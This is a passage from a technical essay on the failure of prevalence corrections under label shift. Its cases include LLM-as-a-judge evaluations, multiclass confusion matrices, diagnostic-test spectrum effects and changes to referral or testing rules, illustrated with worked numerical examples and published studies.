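Error rates can differ even if nothing has changed over time. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers a platform that uses a language model to label posts. For rare violations, the relative error of the raw count grows with f/θ, and the adjusted count removes this error only if the rates are right. If posts with high risk scores or wide reach are harder to label, the error rates in the weighted sample differ from those in a convenience sample, and the correction is wrong. The adjusted count then has a relative error of about (f′ − f)/[θ(s − f)], which grows without limit as the class gets rarer.

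### Weak classifiers

The divisor s − f, known as Youden's J, measures how well the classifier separates the classes. If both rates rise by one percentage point, the error in the estimated proportion is 1.25 points for a classifier with s = 0.90 and f = 0.10, but 5 points for one with s = 0.60 and f = 0.40.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a language model with a very small J that checks transactions by AI agents and catches only about a fifth of the defect patterns. If such a checker flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate would be 29% to 56%, depending on the error rates assumed. With a sensitivity of 20%, the estimate is 50% if there are no false positives and 33% if the false positive rate is 5%. The paper presents its correction as a rough illustration, partly because it measured sensitivity per defect pattern, while the flags are per conversation turn.

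The adjusted count is in wide use again, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, because language models are being used to grade other models' answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) allows the share of correct answers to differ between the labelled sample and the test set, but assumes that the judge's error rates on correct and on incorrect answers are the same in both. This is the label-shift assumption applied to the judge's verdicts. The argument for making it is that evaluators commonly use the same judge and prompt in both samples.

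*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this is not enough, because a judge's error rates can depend on which model's answers it reads. The paper compares the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| Subject | True difference | Raw verdicts | Adjusted with shared error rates | Adjusted with separate error rates |
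|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same rates turned Gemma's small lead into a large deficit and made that deficit seem certain. This was worse than not correcting. Using separate rates for each model removed the false certainty, but J was so low that the interval was too wide to be useful.

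The math result is more worrying for ordinary use. The judge's J values were 0.40 and 0.52, and the confidence interval for their difference included zero, so a check would not have rejected shared rates. Yet the interval for the adjusted comparison still excluded the true value. A violation too small to detect in the labelled data can therefore determine the result of a close comparison.

### Several classes

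With more than two classes, let A be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the share of class j that the classifier predicts as class i, measured in the source. Let A′ be the same matrix in the target, and θ the vector of true target proportions. The predicted shares are A′θ, the analyst multiplies them by A⁻¹, and so

error = A⁻¹(A′ − A)θ

Inverting A extends the division by s − f to more than two classes. How much the inversion amplifies a violation depends on which classes the violation affects. For example, a classifier may separate healthy people from pneumonia patients fairly well but often confuse viral with bacterial pneumonia.

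| Predicted class | Healthy | Viral | Bacterial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Viral | 5% | 50% | 40% |
| Bacterial | 5% | 40% | 50% |

In the target, 80% of people are healthy and 10% have each kind of pneumonia. Viral cases now look a little more like bacterial ones, so the classifier labels 40% of viral cases viral and 50% bacterial. This changes the prediction for only one person in a hundred, but the corrected estimate is 0% viral and 20% bacterial, a ten-point error in each. If one person in a hundred had instead moved from "healthy" to the two pneumonia predictions equally, the estimated proportion of healthy people would have been off by only 1.25 points.

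The worst amplification is one divided by the smallest singular value of A, which is 0.1 here, so errors can grow up to 10 times. An analyst can compute this before deployment and see which classes it involves. In this example, the separate estimates for the two kinds of pneumonia are useless, but their total is still exactly 20%, so merging them into one class would give a reliable estimate.

### Whether maximum likelihood is safer

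Maximum likelihood was the more accurate method in the experiments by Garg and colleagues, but label shift held exactly in all of them. With two classes and hard predictions, it has no advantage over the adjusted count, because both give the same estimate whenever the adjusted count lies between 0 and 100%. Garg and colleagues also work out an example in which a classifier reports a probability c that doesn't match its true accuracy a. The error they derive is, up to a constant factor, the formula above with s = c, f = 1 − c, s′ = a and f′ = 1 − a. Their classifier is miscalibrated in the source, but a change in the inputs can produce the same mismatch in the target.

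With finer scores, the adjusted count and maximum likelihood can give different errors, and either error can be larger. In the screening program with three score bands, the true prevalence is 10% and the adjusted count gives 20%. If all the new false positives have middle scores, maximum likelihood gives 15.5%, because the share of high scores is still consistent with a low prevalence. If they all have high scores, maximum likelihood gives 21.4%. With the look-alike condition, which produces an exact mixture, both methods give 20%.

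Lecestre proves a general bound for maximum likelihood and for a related robust estimator. It requires independent target cases and linearly independent class distributions, but the target need not be an exact mixture. For n target cases and k classes, and for any proportions β, the estimate β̂ satisfies, with probability at least 1 − e^(−ξ),

C‖β̂ − β‖² ≤ H² + [k log(n/k) + ξ]/n

Here ‖β̂ − β‖ is the sum of the absolute errors over the classes, and C is a constant that is larger when the classes are easier to tell apart. H² is the average squared Hellinger distance, which measures difference on a scale from 0 to 1, between the distribution of the target cases and the mixture with proportions β. The bound assumes the source class distributions are known. Errors in estimating them add another term.

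As n grows, the last term vanishes and H² remains. If a share λ of the target cases comes from an unknown distribution, H² is at most λ whatever that distribution is, so the error in the other classes' proportions grows at most in proportion to the square root of λ. This limits the effect of contamination, but it doesn't make maximum likelihood safer than the adjusted count. The same contamination changes the adjusted count by λ(c − r)/(s − f), where c is the positive rate among the contaminating cases and r is the rate among the others. In the screening program, 1% contamination can add at most 0.9 points to the adjusted count.

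Lecestre's bound is also far too loose to give a useful error range for an actual estimate. Constants in the proof are as large as 2.1 million. Even with two perfectly separated classes and no contamination, the bound is consistent with any prevalence from 0 to 100% until the target sample exceeds 300 million cases. The analysis includes no experiments and refers instead to a 2002 numerical study by Saerens and colleagues, who introduced the maximum-likelihood method.

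Using more features can give stronger protection against some kinds of contamination. *Label Shift Quantification with Robustness Guarantees via Distribution Feature Matching* (Dussap, Blanchard and Chérief-Abdellatif, 2023) studies estimators that summarize each distribution by its average features and find the mixture of source classes closest to the target. With hard predictions, there are only as many equations as unknown proportions, so any mismatch changes the estimate. With more features, part of the mismatch can be orthogonal to every possible mixture, and with enough data this part does not distort the estimate.

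Their best method compares cases with a Gaussian kernel, which treats distant points as almost unrelated. It also allows the estimated proportions of the known classes to add up to less than 100%. In simulations with five known classes and up to 30% contamination, it did clearly better than the confusion-matrix method when the foreign cases were far from the known classes or spread evenly over the data. This advantage disappeared when the foreign cases were close to the known classes.

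Dussap and colleagues found a similar advantage in real blood-cell measurements from seven laboratories. They hid one cell type at a time from the source, and the advantage grew with the hidden type's share. Because measurements varied widely between laboratories, they took the source and target from the same laboratory. The experiment therefore tests the effect of a missing class, but not of a change in the known classes.

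The evidence favors no method when the known classes themselves change. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) simulated several kinds of shift and found that every method tested became markedly worse when class-conditional distributions changed, even the maximum-likelihood method, which had been among the best under label shift. The large benchmark discussed later also covers the estimation of class proportions under such changes.

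### From assumed error rates to a range of prevalence

An analyst who doubts that s and f still hold can replace each with a range. Suppose the target sensitivity lies between s₁ and s₂ and the false positive rate between f₁ and f₂, with f₂ below s₁. The corrected prevalence falls as either rate rises, so the extremes are

lowest = (r − f₂)/(s₂ − f₂) and highest = (r − f₁)/(s₁ − f₁)

with anything below 0 or above 100% cut off at those limits. If r is below f₁ or above s₂, then no prevalence fits and the assumed ranges are wrong, apart from sampling error.

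In the screening program, which has a positive rate of 26%, a sensitivity of 85% to 95% and a false positive rate of 5% to 15% give a prevalence between 14% and 26%. If the analyst knows that the classifier can only have deteriorated, so that sensitivity is 85% to 90% and the false positive rate is 10% to 15%, the range narrows to 15% to 21%. In the rare-disease example, a sensitivity of 80% to 95% and a false positive rate of 3% to 7% give a prevalence between 0 and 5%, so the positive rate is nearly useless for estimating prevalence, however many people take the test.

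The same calculation can show how large a violation would have to be to change a decision. If the program would act at a prevalence of 15% or more, its estimate of 20% supports action unless the false positive rate has risen from 10% to above 14.7%, with sensitivity unchanged. A radiologist or engineer may be able to judge whether such a rise is plausible. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* uses a cruder version of this method, allowing an error of up to five points in each arm's prevalence and therefore up to ten in each difference between arms. Of its three differences, +2, +7 and −17 points, only −17 is certain to keep its sign.

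Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, applied such ranges early in the COVID-19 pandemic. He assumed that the tests had perfect specificity and a sensitivity between 70% and 95%. If 10% of tests are positive, prevalence among the people tested is between 10.5% and 14.3%. He also bounded how strongly testing targeted infected people, to extend the result to the whole population.

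Stoye's method bounds the test's sensitivity, whereas Manski and Molinari had earlier bounded the share of negative results that are correct. They assumed a range of 60% to 90%, which gives a prevalence among the tested of 19% to 46% in the same example. But that share depends on prevalence, so assuming a range for it partly assumes the prevalence being estimated. Their range would imply that at least 10% of the people tested were infected even if every test came back negative. With 10% of tests positive, it also implies a sensitivity between 22% and 53%, which Stoye considers far below any plausible value.

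The medical literature supported Stoye's sensitivity range of 70% to 95%. Systematic reviews put the lower end of current estimates at about 70%, and Cornell University had used the same range in planning its reopening. He warns that sensitivity may depend on who takes the test, since people without symptoms can carry less virus. His bounds allow sensitivity to vary from place to place within the range, but the range has to suit the people in the target. If the reference test used to measure the published rates makes mistakes, those rates are also known only within a range. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) derives the smallest range of prevalence that follows.

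A confidence interval for the source error rates does not account for a change in those rates in the target data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to estimate how often different reviewers' comments on a paper are similar. Its intervals account for sampling error in the judge's sensitivity (87%) and specificity (97%). But the labelled sample contained no pairs of two human reviewers, and the paper calls the transfer of the error rates to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". If the false positive rate is higher for those pairs, each additional percentage point raises the estimate by as much as 1.2 points, and the intervals do not include this error.

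Variation between sites or periods is a better guide than sampling error to how much the rates might change, if someone has measured them at several sites or periods. At Duke, the 95% confidence interval for the breast-mass model's false positive rate runs from about 28% to 58%. Emory's rate was 86%, well outside that interval. Without measurements from other sites or periods, the analyst needs a labelled sample from the target to measure the new rates.

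## Diagnostic tests when the mix of mild and severe disease changes

A test's sensitivity is an average over everyone who has the disease, and many tests catch severe disease more often than mild disease. If patients with the disease are less ill in deployment than in the validation study, such a test becomes less sensitive, even though it works as well as before on any given patient.

Let π be the severe share of diseased people in the source, so that

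p(x|diseased) = π p(x|severe) + (1 − π) p(x|mild)

Suppose severe cases look the same in the source and the target, and so do mild cases, but the severe share changes to π′. Then

q(x|diseased) − p(x|diseased) = (π′ − π) [p(x|severe) − p(x|mild)]

The difference is zero only if the mix stays the same or if severe and mild cases have the same distribution of inputs. Otherwise, the label-shift assumption fails. Sensitivity changes by (π′ − π) times the difference between sensitivity in severe disease and sensitivity in mild disease.

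Suppose a test catches 95% of severe cases and 60% of mild ones. If 60% of diseased people in the source have severe disease, overall sensitivity is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.81. If the severe share is only 30% in the target, sensitivity falls to 0.705. With a specificity of 90% and a true prevalence of 20%, the positive rate in the target is 22.1%, and the adjusted count gives a prevalence estimate of (0.221 − 0.10)/(0.81 − 0.10), or 17%. Because specificity hasn't changed, the estimate is about 15% too low in relative terms at any prevalence.

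Prevalence and the mix of mild and severe disease often change together. Suppose that of every 100 people tested in the source, 6 have severe disease and 4 have mild disease. A screening campaign then brings in more people at an early stage, so that 6 of every 100 have severe disease and 14 have mild disease. The extra mild cases double the prevalence from 10% to 20% and halve the severe share of cases from 60% to 30%. The adjusted count rises only from 10% to 17%.

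In this example, the error matters most for people who test negative. A hospital using the estimated prevalence and the old sensitivity would calculate that 4% of them have the disease, but the true share is nearly 8%. For people who test positive, the calculated probability of 62% is close to the true 64%.

### Alternative conditions among people without the disease

Specificity is also an average over everyone without the disease. In a hospital, most of these people have some other condition. If ρⱼ is the share of non-diseased people who have condition j, and fⱼ is their false positive rate, then the overall false positive rate is f = Σⱼ ρⱼ fⱼ. This rate can change when the shares change, unless the test is equally specific for every condition.

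Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give an example from a study of emergency patients who were short of breath. The test measured BNP, a hormone whose blood level rises in acute heart failure. Of the 842 patients without acute heart failure, 72 had a chronic weakness of the left side of the heart but were breathless for another reason, such as bronchitis. Their BNP levels averaged 346 pg/mL, against 110 for the other 770. At a cutoff of 100 pg/mL, specificity was 76%. Without those 72 patients, it would have been about 82%, which implies that nearly all of them tested positive.

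Suppose a heart clinic uses the same test, and such patients make up a quarter of the people there without acute heart failure. Specificity would fall to about 65%. If sensitivity is 90% and the true prevalence is 20%, an adjusted count that uses the old specificity gives about 34%. The error is 14 points, compared with 3 in the severity example, although the test's error rate changes by about the same amount. The error is larger here mainly because 80% of the people tested don't have the disease. The look-alike condition in the screening program is an extreme version of this problem.

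### From early warnings to clinical measurements

Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, credit Ransohoff and Feinstein with first describing the spectrum effect, in 1978. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein gave two reasons why many tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. Investigators had studied too narrow a range of patients, both with and without the disease, and they had not kept the interpretation of the test independent of the diagnosis. The two examples were the carcinoembryonic antigen test, which doctors had hoped would detect cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test, which they had hoped would detect bacterial infection.

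A study that compares very sick patients with very healthy volunteers makes a test look better than it will be in practice, but the size of this effect is uncertain. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* cites a review that compared studies by their diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. The ratio was 4.9 times as high in studies of this kind as in other studies, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so the result is also consistent with the design making no difference.

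*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs et al., 1992) measured the effect within a single clinical setting, using the urine dipstick, a strip that detects signs of a urinary tract infection. Clinicians at an urban emergency department and walk-in clinic recorded the symptoms of 366 consecutive adults and estimated each patient's probability of infection. Technicians who didn't know these estimates then did the dipstick test and a bacterial culture.

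Among the 107 patients whose estimated probability of infection was above 50%, the dipstick caught 92% of culture-confirmed infections (95% interval 82% to 98%). Among the other 259, who had fewer typical symptoms, it caught 56%. The upper limit of the interval for this second group was 79%, so the group probably contained fewer than about 20 infections. (The printed lower limit of 3% is probably a misprint for about 30%.) If a clinic used the 92% figure to adjust its count of positive tests in patients like those in the second group, its prevalence estimate would be at most 61% of the true value, assuming both groups had the same false positive rate.

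Smaller differences can also cause large errors when a test is weak. *Evaluation of the diagnostic performance of the urine dipstick test* reports a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 60% for inpatients in Kenyan hospitals, compared with 63% and 74% for outpatients. The reported predictive values imply that about 75% of the outpatients had an infection. An adjusted count using the inpatient rates would have given about 48%.

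The clearest example of an effect on prevalence estimates comes from testing for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that infects the stomach. In *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test*, Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues (2009) compared 106 shipyard workers in Portugal with 102 hospital outpatients in Mozambique, all with indigestion. Pathologists looked for the bacterium in stomach tissue under a microscope. The reference standard was PCR, which detects the bacterium's DNA.

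| | Portugal | Mozambique |
|---|---|---|
| Infected according to PCR | 98.1% | 93.1% |
| Infected according to the microscope | 95.3% | 63.7% |
| Sensitivity of the microscope | 96.2% | 66.3% |
| Mild infections among those found by both methods | 5.0% | 20.6% |

Infection was nearly universal in both groups, but it appeared much rarer in Mozambique under the microscope. Correcting the Mozambican result with the Portuguese sensitivity raises it only from 64% to 66%, even assuming no false positives. Lunet and colleagues suggest that differences in sensitivity may help explain why microscope-based estimates for African patients with indigestion range from 25% in Uganda to 97% in Ghana.

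Lunet and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to lighter infections, in which bacteria are easier to miss. The same experienced pathologists read both sets of samples, and sensitivity in Mozambique was still 66% after excluding patients who had taken drugs to eliminate the bacterium. But a change in the mix of mild and heavier infections may not be the whole explanation. If all the infections missed under the microscope were mild, then microscopy detected 5 of 9 mild infections in Portugal and 13 of 45 in Mozambique. These numbers are too small to establish a difference, but "mild" infections may have been lighter in Mozambique. In that case, even separate sensitivities for mild and heavier infections would not have transferred between the countries.

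### Accuracy and prevalence across thousands of studies

If a diagnostic test's sensitivity and specificity were stable, they would show no consistent relationship with prevalence. Leeflang and colleagues (2013) examined this by reanalyzing 23 meta-analyses, each of a different test, which together contained 416 studies. Within each meta-analysis, they modeled how sensitivity and specificity varied with each study's prevalence. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) followed up this work.

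Sensitivity or specificity had a statistically significant relationship with prevalence in 8 of the 23 meta-analyses. Specificity tended to be lower where prevalence was higher, by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each additional percentage point of prevalence. Sensitivity showed no consistent pattern. Between the lowest and highest prevalence in the same meta-analysis, estimated sensitivity or specificity changed by 0 to 40 percentage points.

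One of the largest changes was in CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At a prevalence of 25%, estimated sensitivity was 69% and specificity 97%. At a prevalence of 82%, the estimates were 98% and 58%. An adjusted count that applies the first pair of rates to the second setting gives a prevalence of 129%. Applying the second pair to the first setting gives −40%.

Murad and colleagues analyzed 6,909 studies from 552 meta-analyses in the Cochrane database of systematic reviews. Like Leeflang and colleagues, they excluded case–control studies, in which investigators choose the proportion of diseased people. They divided the studies in each meta-analysis into quarters by prevalence and compared the odds of a correct result across the quarters. The last two columns of the table apply their odds ratios to a test with 81% sensitivity and 90% specificity in the lowest quarter.

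| Prevalence within the meta-analysis | Odds ratio for sensitivity | Odds ratio for specificity | Example sensitivity | Example specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 | 81% | 90% |
| Second quarter | 1.17 | 0.74 | 83% | 87% |
| Third quarter | 1.32 | 0.65 | 85% | 85% |
| Highest quarter | 1.47 | 0.47 | 86% | 81% |

If an analyst measured the example test in the lowest quarter and used it in the highest, where the true prevalence was 40%, the adjusted estimate would be 51%. This is an average pattern, and a particular test may change much more or not at all.

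Murad and colleagues also compared studies with a prevalence above 75% with those at 25% or below, and found odds ratios of 1.98 for sensitivity and 0.28 for specificity. The specificity result is close to that of Leeflang and colleagues, whose average slope implies an odds ratio of about 0.30 for a 60-point rise in prevalence. The two studies differ on sensitivity, perhaps because the earlier one was too small to detect the pattern.

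### Why accuracy varies with prevalence

Prevalence cannot change sensitivity directly, because sensitivity depends only on people who have the disease. Something else must affect both, and a change in case mix would do so. Usher-Smith and colleagues use a simulation to show how this could produce the observed pattern. In the simulation, people have the disease if their true value on some measure, such as blood sugar for diabetes, is above a cutoff. The test measures this value with some error, so most mistakes occur near the cutoff. If the whole population's values rise, more people have the disease and a larger share of them are well above the cutoff, so sensitivity rises. People without the disease are now closer to the cutoff, so specificity falls.

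In this simulation, label shift holds for the underlying measurement but fails for the diagnosis, which is the problem Choi noted with grouped responses.

The mix of mild and severe disease can also change when prevalence barely changes. Petraco, Dehbi and colleagues (2018), in *Effects of disease severity distribution on the performance of quantitative diagnostic methods*, simulated a rapid cholesterol test with the same measurement error in two samples. The validation sample had a wide range of cholesterol levels, while most people in the primary care sample were near the cutoff. Sensitivity fell from 95% in the validation sample to 84% in the primary care sample, and the reported likelihood ratios imply that specificity fell from 96% to 81%.

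At a prevalence of 50%, these changes almost cancel in the adjusted count, which gives 52%. But the correction for individual patients gives people who test positive a 96% probability of high cholesterol, when the true figure is 82%. A similar prevalence, or even an accurate estimate of it, is therefore not evidence that the case mix is the same.

Another possible explanation is that the people reading a test use a lower threshold for a positive result when they expect more disease. This raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, just as a change in case mix can. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, analyzed cervical smears from 1,320 women at routine screening and 461 at referral clinics. In ordinary readings, screening had a specificity of 94% and a sensitivity of 70%, and the clinics had a specificity of 60% and a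 sensitivity of 93%. When pathologists read the smears without knowing the women's histories, the gap in specificity narrowed from 34 points to 15, and the gap in sensitivity from 23 to 14.

The readers' expectations therefore seem to explain much of the difference, though the blinded readings also used two pathologists and a consensus procedure. A classifier with a fixed threshold has no such expectations, so part of the variation in human readings should not carry over to it. The rest may carry over, since the women at the clinics also had different disease. Murad and colleagues found similar associations across types of test, including blood tests, where a reader's expectations should matter less than in a physical examination.

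Errors in the reference standard can produce the same pattern without any change in the test or the patients. When a disease is common, many people the reference standard classifies as healthy actually have it. If the new test correctly flags them, the study counts those results as false positives, which lowers the test's apparent specificity. When the disease is rare, many people the standard classifies as diseased are healthy, which lowers apparent sensitivity. The table shows the result for a test with a true sensitivity and specificity of 90%, assuming the reference standard is 95% accurate in both groups and its errors are independent of the test's.

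| True prevalence | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 90% |
| 50% | 86% | 86% |
| 80% | 89% | 76% |

Kohn and colleagues consider independent errors less common than errors in which both tests miss the same mild cases. These shared errors make the new test look better than it is. In a study of whooping cough, PCR found 5 of the 8 infections that culture had found, a sensitivity of 63%. PCR found 10 of the 27 infections identified by a fuller set of tests, or 37%.

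Errors in the reference standard could explain part of the classic dipstick result. *Reevaluating the true diagnostic accuracy of dipstick tests* uses a statistical model that treats culture as fallible, and finds much better accuracy than a direct comparison with culture does, including a sensitivity of 98% for the dipstick's white-cell test. Where infection is unlikely, a larger share of positive cultures will be false, so the 56% sensitivity in Lachs and colleagues' second group may be too low. If the dipstick's true error rates were stable, label shift could still hold with infection as the label, even though it fails with a positive culture as the label. The analyst would then need to correct the source rates for errors in the culture.

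Study design and the choice of test can also make sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. If doctors mainly verify positive results, and a study includes only verified patients, its prevalence and sensitivity will be too high and its specificity too low. *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a reply to Murad and colleagues, objects that their data combine different tests for different diseases, so that a result for pulmonary embolism has no logical connection with one for *H. pylori*. It also argues that low-prevalence settings require very high specificity. If doctors choose more specific tests where a disease is rare, specificity will vary with prevalence across the data even if each test's specificity is constant.

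This objection is stronger against the comparison of studies above 75% prevalence with those below 25% than against the comparison by quarters, because studies in the first comparison may concern different diseases. Murad and colleagues defined the quarters within each meta-analysis, but studies in the same meta-analysis can still use different thresholds. Leeflang and colleagues checked several recorded features, including the clinical setting, how patients were referred and whether everyone received the reference test. In 6 of the 7 meta-analyses they could check, prevalence explained the variation in specificity better than any of these features. But many of the original studies described their patients poorly, so this doesn't show that case mix was the cause.

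We therefore can't tell from the large studies how much of the pattern comes from case mix. They do show that a published sensitivity or specificity is least reliable when prevalence has changed, which is when an analyst wants to use the label-shift correction.

### Correcting for the mix

Weisenthal and Chowdhry (2025), in *The information mismatch, and how to fix it*, point out that studies still define sensitivity and specificity without adjusting for patients' characteristics, despite repeated recommendations to adjust for them. An analyst who has separate rates for each level of severity can calculate the overall rate for a new mix. Petraco and colleagues propose plotting a test's accuracy at each true level of the measured quantity. Their cholesterol test was less than 90% accurate between 5.2 and 6.3 mmol/L, and the plots for their two samples were almost identical. However, the analyst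 can't calculate overall accuracy in a new population without knowing the distribution of true levels there, which unlabeled test results don't show directly.

Finer test results can sometimes supply the missing information. If severe cases, mild cases and healthy people each produce the same distribution of test results as before, label shift holds for these three classes even though it fails for "diseased" and "healthy". Three score bands can then determine the three proportions, which a yes-or-no result can't do. The next table divides the positive results in the severity example into high and middle scores.

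| Score band | Severe disease | Mild disease | No disease | All target cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 25% | 2% | 9.9% |
| Middle | 15% | 35% | 8% | 12.2% |
| Low | 5% | 40% | 90% | 77.9% |

Solving the three equations gives 6% severe disease and 14% mild disease, which add up to the correct total of 20%. However, this total has more sampling error than the ordinary adjusted count. With 1,000 target cases, its standard error is 3.0 points instead of 1.8, even if the source rates are known exactly. The method also requires source labels that record severity and a test that distinguishes mild disease from both severe disease and no disease.

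Without separate severity classes, the change in mix would be hard to notice. The best mixture of the original diseased and healthy classes differs from the target by only 0.9 percentage points in the cumulative shares, which is about the size of the sampling error with 2,000 target cases.

An analyst who has only yes-or-no results can still use a range for the share of cases that are severe. If clinicians expect that share to be between 20% and 60%, sensitivity is between 67% and 81%. The positive rate of 22.1% then gives a prevalence between 17% and 21%, provided that specificity is still 90%. A similar range for specificity is harder to justify, because the analyst would need to know which other conditions the patients have and how often each causes a false positive.

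## Classifiers when testing, referral or triage rules change

A new rule about who gets tested can also change sensitivity and specificity, even if the disease is as common and as severe as before. A health agency may limit tests to people with a fever, family doctors may start referring only doubtful cases, or a hospital may cancel routine operations. The classifier then receives a different selection of people from the same population.

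### A model of who reaches the classifier

Let a(x, y) be the probability that a person with inputs x and class y reached the classifier under the old rule, and let b(x, y) be the same probability under the new rule. The ratio k(x, y) = b(x, y)/a(x, y) describes the change. If the population stays the same,

q(x, y) = p(x, y) k(x, y) / K

where K is the average of k over the source. Within class y,

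q(x|y) = p(x|y) k(x, y) / K_y

where K_y is the average of k over the source cases in that class.

If k depends only on the class, it equals K_y and cancels, so label shift holds. If k depends only on the inputs, it multiplies the probability of every class at x by the same factor, so q(y|x) = p(y|x), which is covariate shift. If k depends on both, neither assumption holds in general.

Whether label shift holds depends only on how the rule changes. The old and new rules may both favor people with a cough, and label shift still holds if the new rule doubles every diseased person's chance of a test, with or without a cough. But few rules select people by class alone, because the test is meant to find out the class. Contact tracing comes close, since contact with a known case makes infection more likely without changing its symptoms. However, tracing also finds people earlier in the infection,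 when their symptoms may be different.

Most rules act on symptoms, age or a doctor's impression. If x includes everything the rule uses, the result is covariate shift. If the rule uses a symptom that x leaves out, k usually depends on both x and y, because the symptom carries extra information about the disease. However, label shift holds for x if the symptom is unrelated to x among diseased people and among healthy people, because the rule then changes only the class proportions.

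### Restricting tests to people with a symptom

Suppose 10% of a population has a disease. A symptom is present in 70% of diseased people and 20% of healthy people, and the classifier flags the following shares of each group.

| | With the symptom | Without the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 95% | 60% |
| Healthy | 25% | 5% |

If everyone gets a test, sensitivity is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.845. The false positive rate is 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.09, so specificity is 0.91. If the agency then restricts testing to people with the symptom, sensitivity rises to 0.95 and specificity falls to 0.75.

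Of every 1,000 people, 70 with the disease and 180 without it still get tested, so the true prevalence among those tested is 28%. The classifier flags 44.6% of those tested. With the old true and false positive rates, the adjusted count is (0.446 − 0.09)/(0.845 − 0.09), or 47%. About 15 of the 19 percentage points of error come from the change in specificity.

An official who multiplied 47% by the 250 people tested would estimate 118 cases, up from 100 when everyone was tested. The number of diseased people in the population has not changed, and the number among those tested has fallen to 70. The correction also gives people who test positive an 89% probability of disease, when the true figure is 60%, and people who test negative a 13% probability, when the true figure is 2.5%.

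A partial restriction causes a smaller error.

| People without the symptom who still get a test | Tests per 1,000 people | True prevalence among the tested | Adjusted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Half | 625 | 14% | 17% |
| One in five | 400 | 19% | 29% |
| None | 250 | 28% | 47% |

Because this rule depends only on the symptom, covariate shift holds if the analyst has recorded both the symptom and the classifier's output. Among source patients with the symptom, 60% of those who tested positive had the disease, and 2.5% of those who tested negative did. These probabilities still apply under the new rule, and averaging them over everyone tested gives the correct 28%.

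This repair fails if the agency widens testing instead. If developers validated the classifier only on people with the symptom, the source data contain nothing about anyone else. Applying the rates of 95% and 25% to the whole population gives a prevalence of −12%.

A rule can also have the opposite effect on both rates. If doctors immediately treat everyone with the symptom and send only the others for the test, sensitivity falls to 60% and specificity rises to 95%.

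### Accuracy before and after referral

A test is usually expected to have higher sensitivity and lower specificity after referral, as in the symptom example. Usher-Smith and colleagues call this the referral filter. In *Variation in sensitivity and specificity of diverse diagnostic tests across health-care settings*, Vijfschagt, Burger and colleagues (2025) checked whether it happens in practice.

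They looked for systematic reviews of tests suitable for use before referral. Each review had to include at least ten studies of the same test, with at least three on patients before referral and three on patients a doctor had referred to a specialist. Of the 11,639 reviews they screened, nine qualified, covering 13 tests and 156 studies. For each test, they pooled sensitivity and specificity separately for the two settings. Median prevalence was 19% before referral and 32% after.

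None of the 13 tests followed the expected pattern of lower sensitivity and higher specificity before referral. Seven had higher sensitivity and lower specificity before referral, two had higher values of both, and four had lower values of both.

Seven of the tests were signs or symptoms, and all seven were more sensitive before referral, by 3 to 30 percentage points. The largest difference was for violent coughing fits as a sign of whooping cough. Their specificity ranged from 12 points lower before referral to 3 points higher.

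The next table shows differences for five other tests. Its last column gives the numerator of the adjusted count's error formula, calculated from these differences for a clinic with 19% prevalence where an analyst uses the rates from referred patients.

| Test | Sensitivity, before minus after referral | Specificity, before minus after referral | Error in the positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid test for influenza A | +21 points | −1 point | +4.8 points |
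| Questionnaire for dementia | +10 | −7 | +7.6 |
| Stool test for bowel disease, lower cutoff | −7 | −19 | +14.1 |
| Stool test for bowel disease, higher cutoff | −11 | 0 | −2.1 |
| Ultrasound for sinusitis | −22 | −7 | +1.5 |

Ultrasound has the largest change in sensitivity but a small error, because its two changes nearly cancel at this prevalence.

Vijfschagt and colleagues suggest several reasons for the differences. Family doctors may be quicker to interpret findings as signs of cancer because missing a case is so serious. Specialists may see more borderline cases, and less experienced examiners may perform ultrasound before referral. Referral can also remove obvious cases from the group that specialists see. Family doctors manage most influenza themselves, and influenza was more common among patients tested before referral than after it.

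The original studies described their patients too poorly to separate these explanations, and many of the estimates were imprecise. For signs and symptoms, the confidence intervals for the two settings overlapped for every test except loss of smell as a sign of COVID-19. The study therefore doesn't establish a direction for each test, but it gives no reason to assume the usual direction. The earlier studies that linked higher prevalence with higher sensitivity and lower specificity had mostly used data from hospital patients.

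### COVID-19 testing

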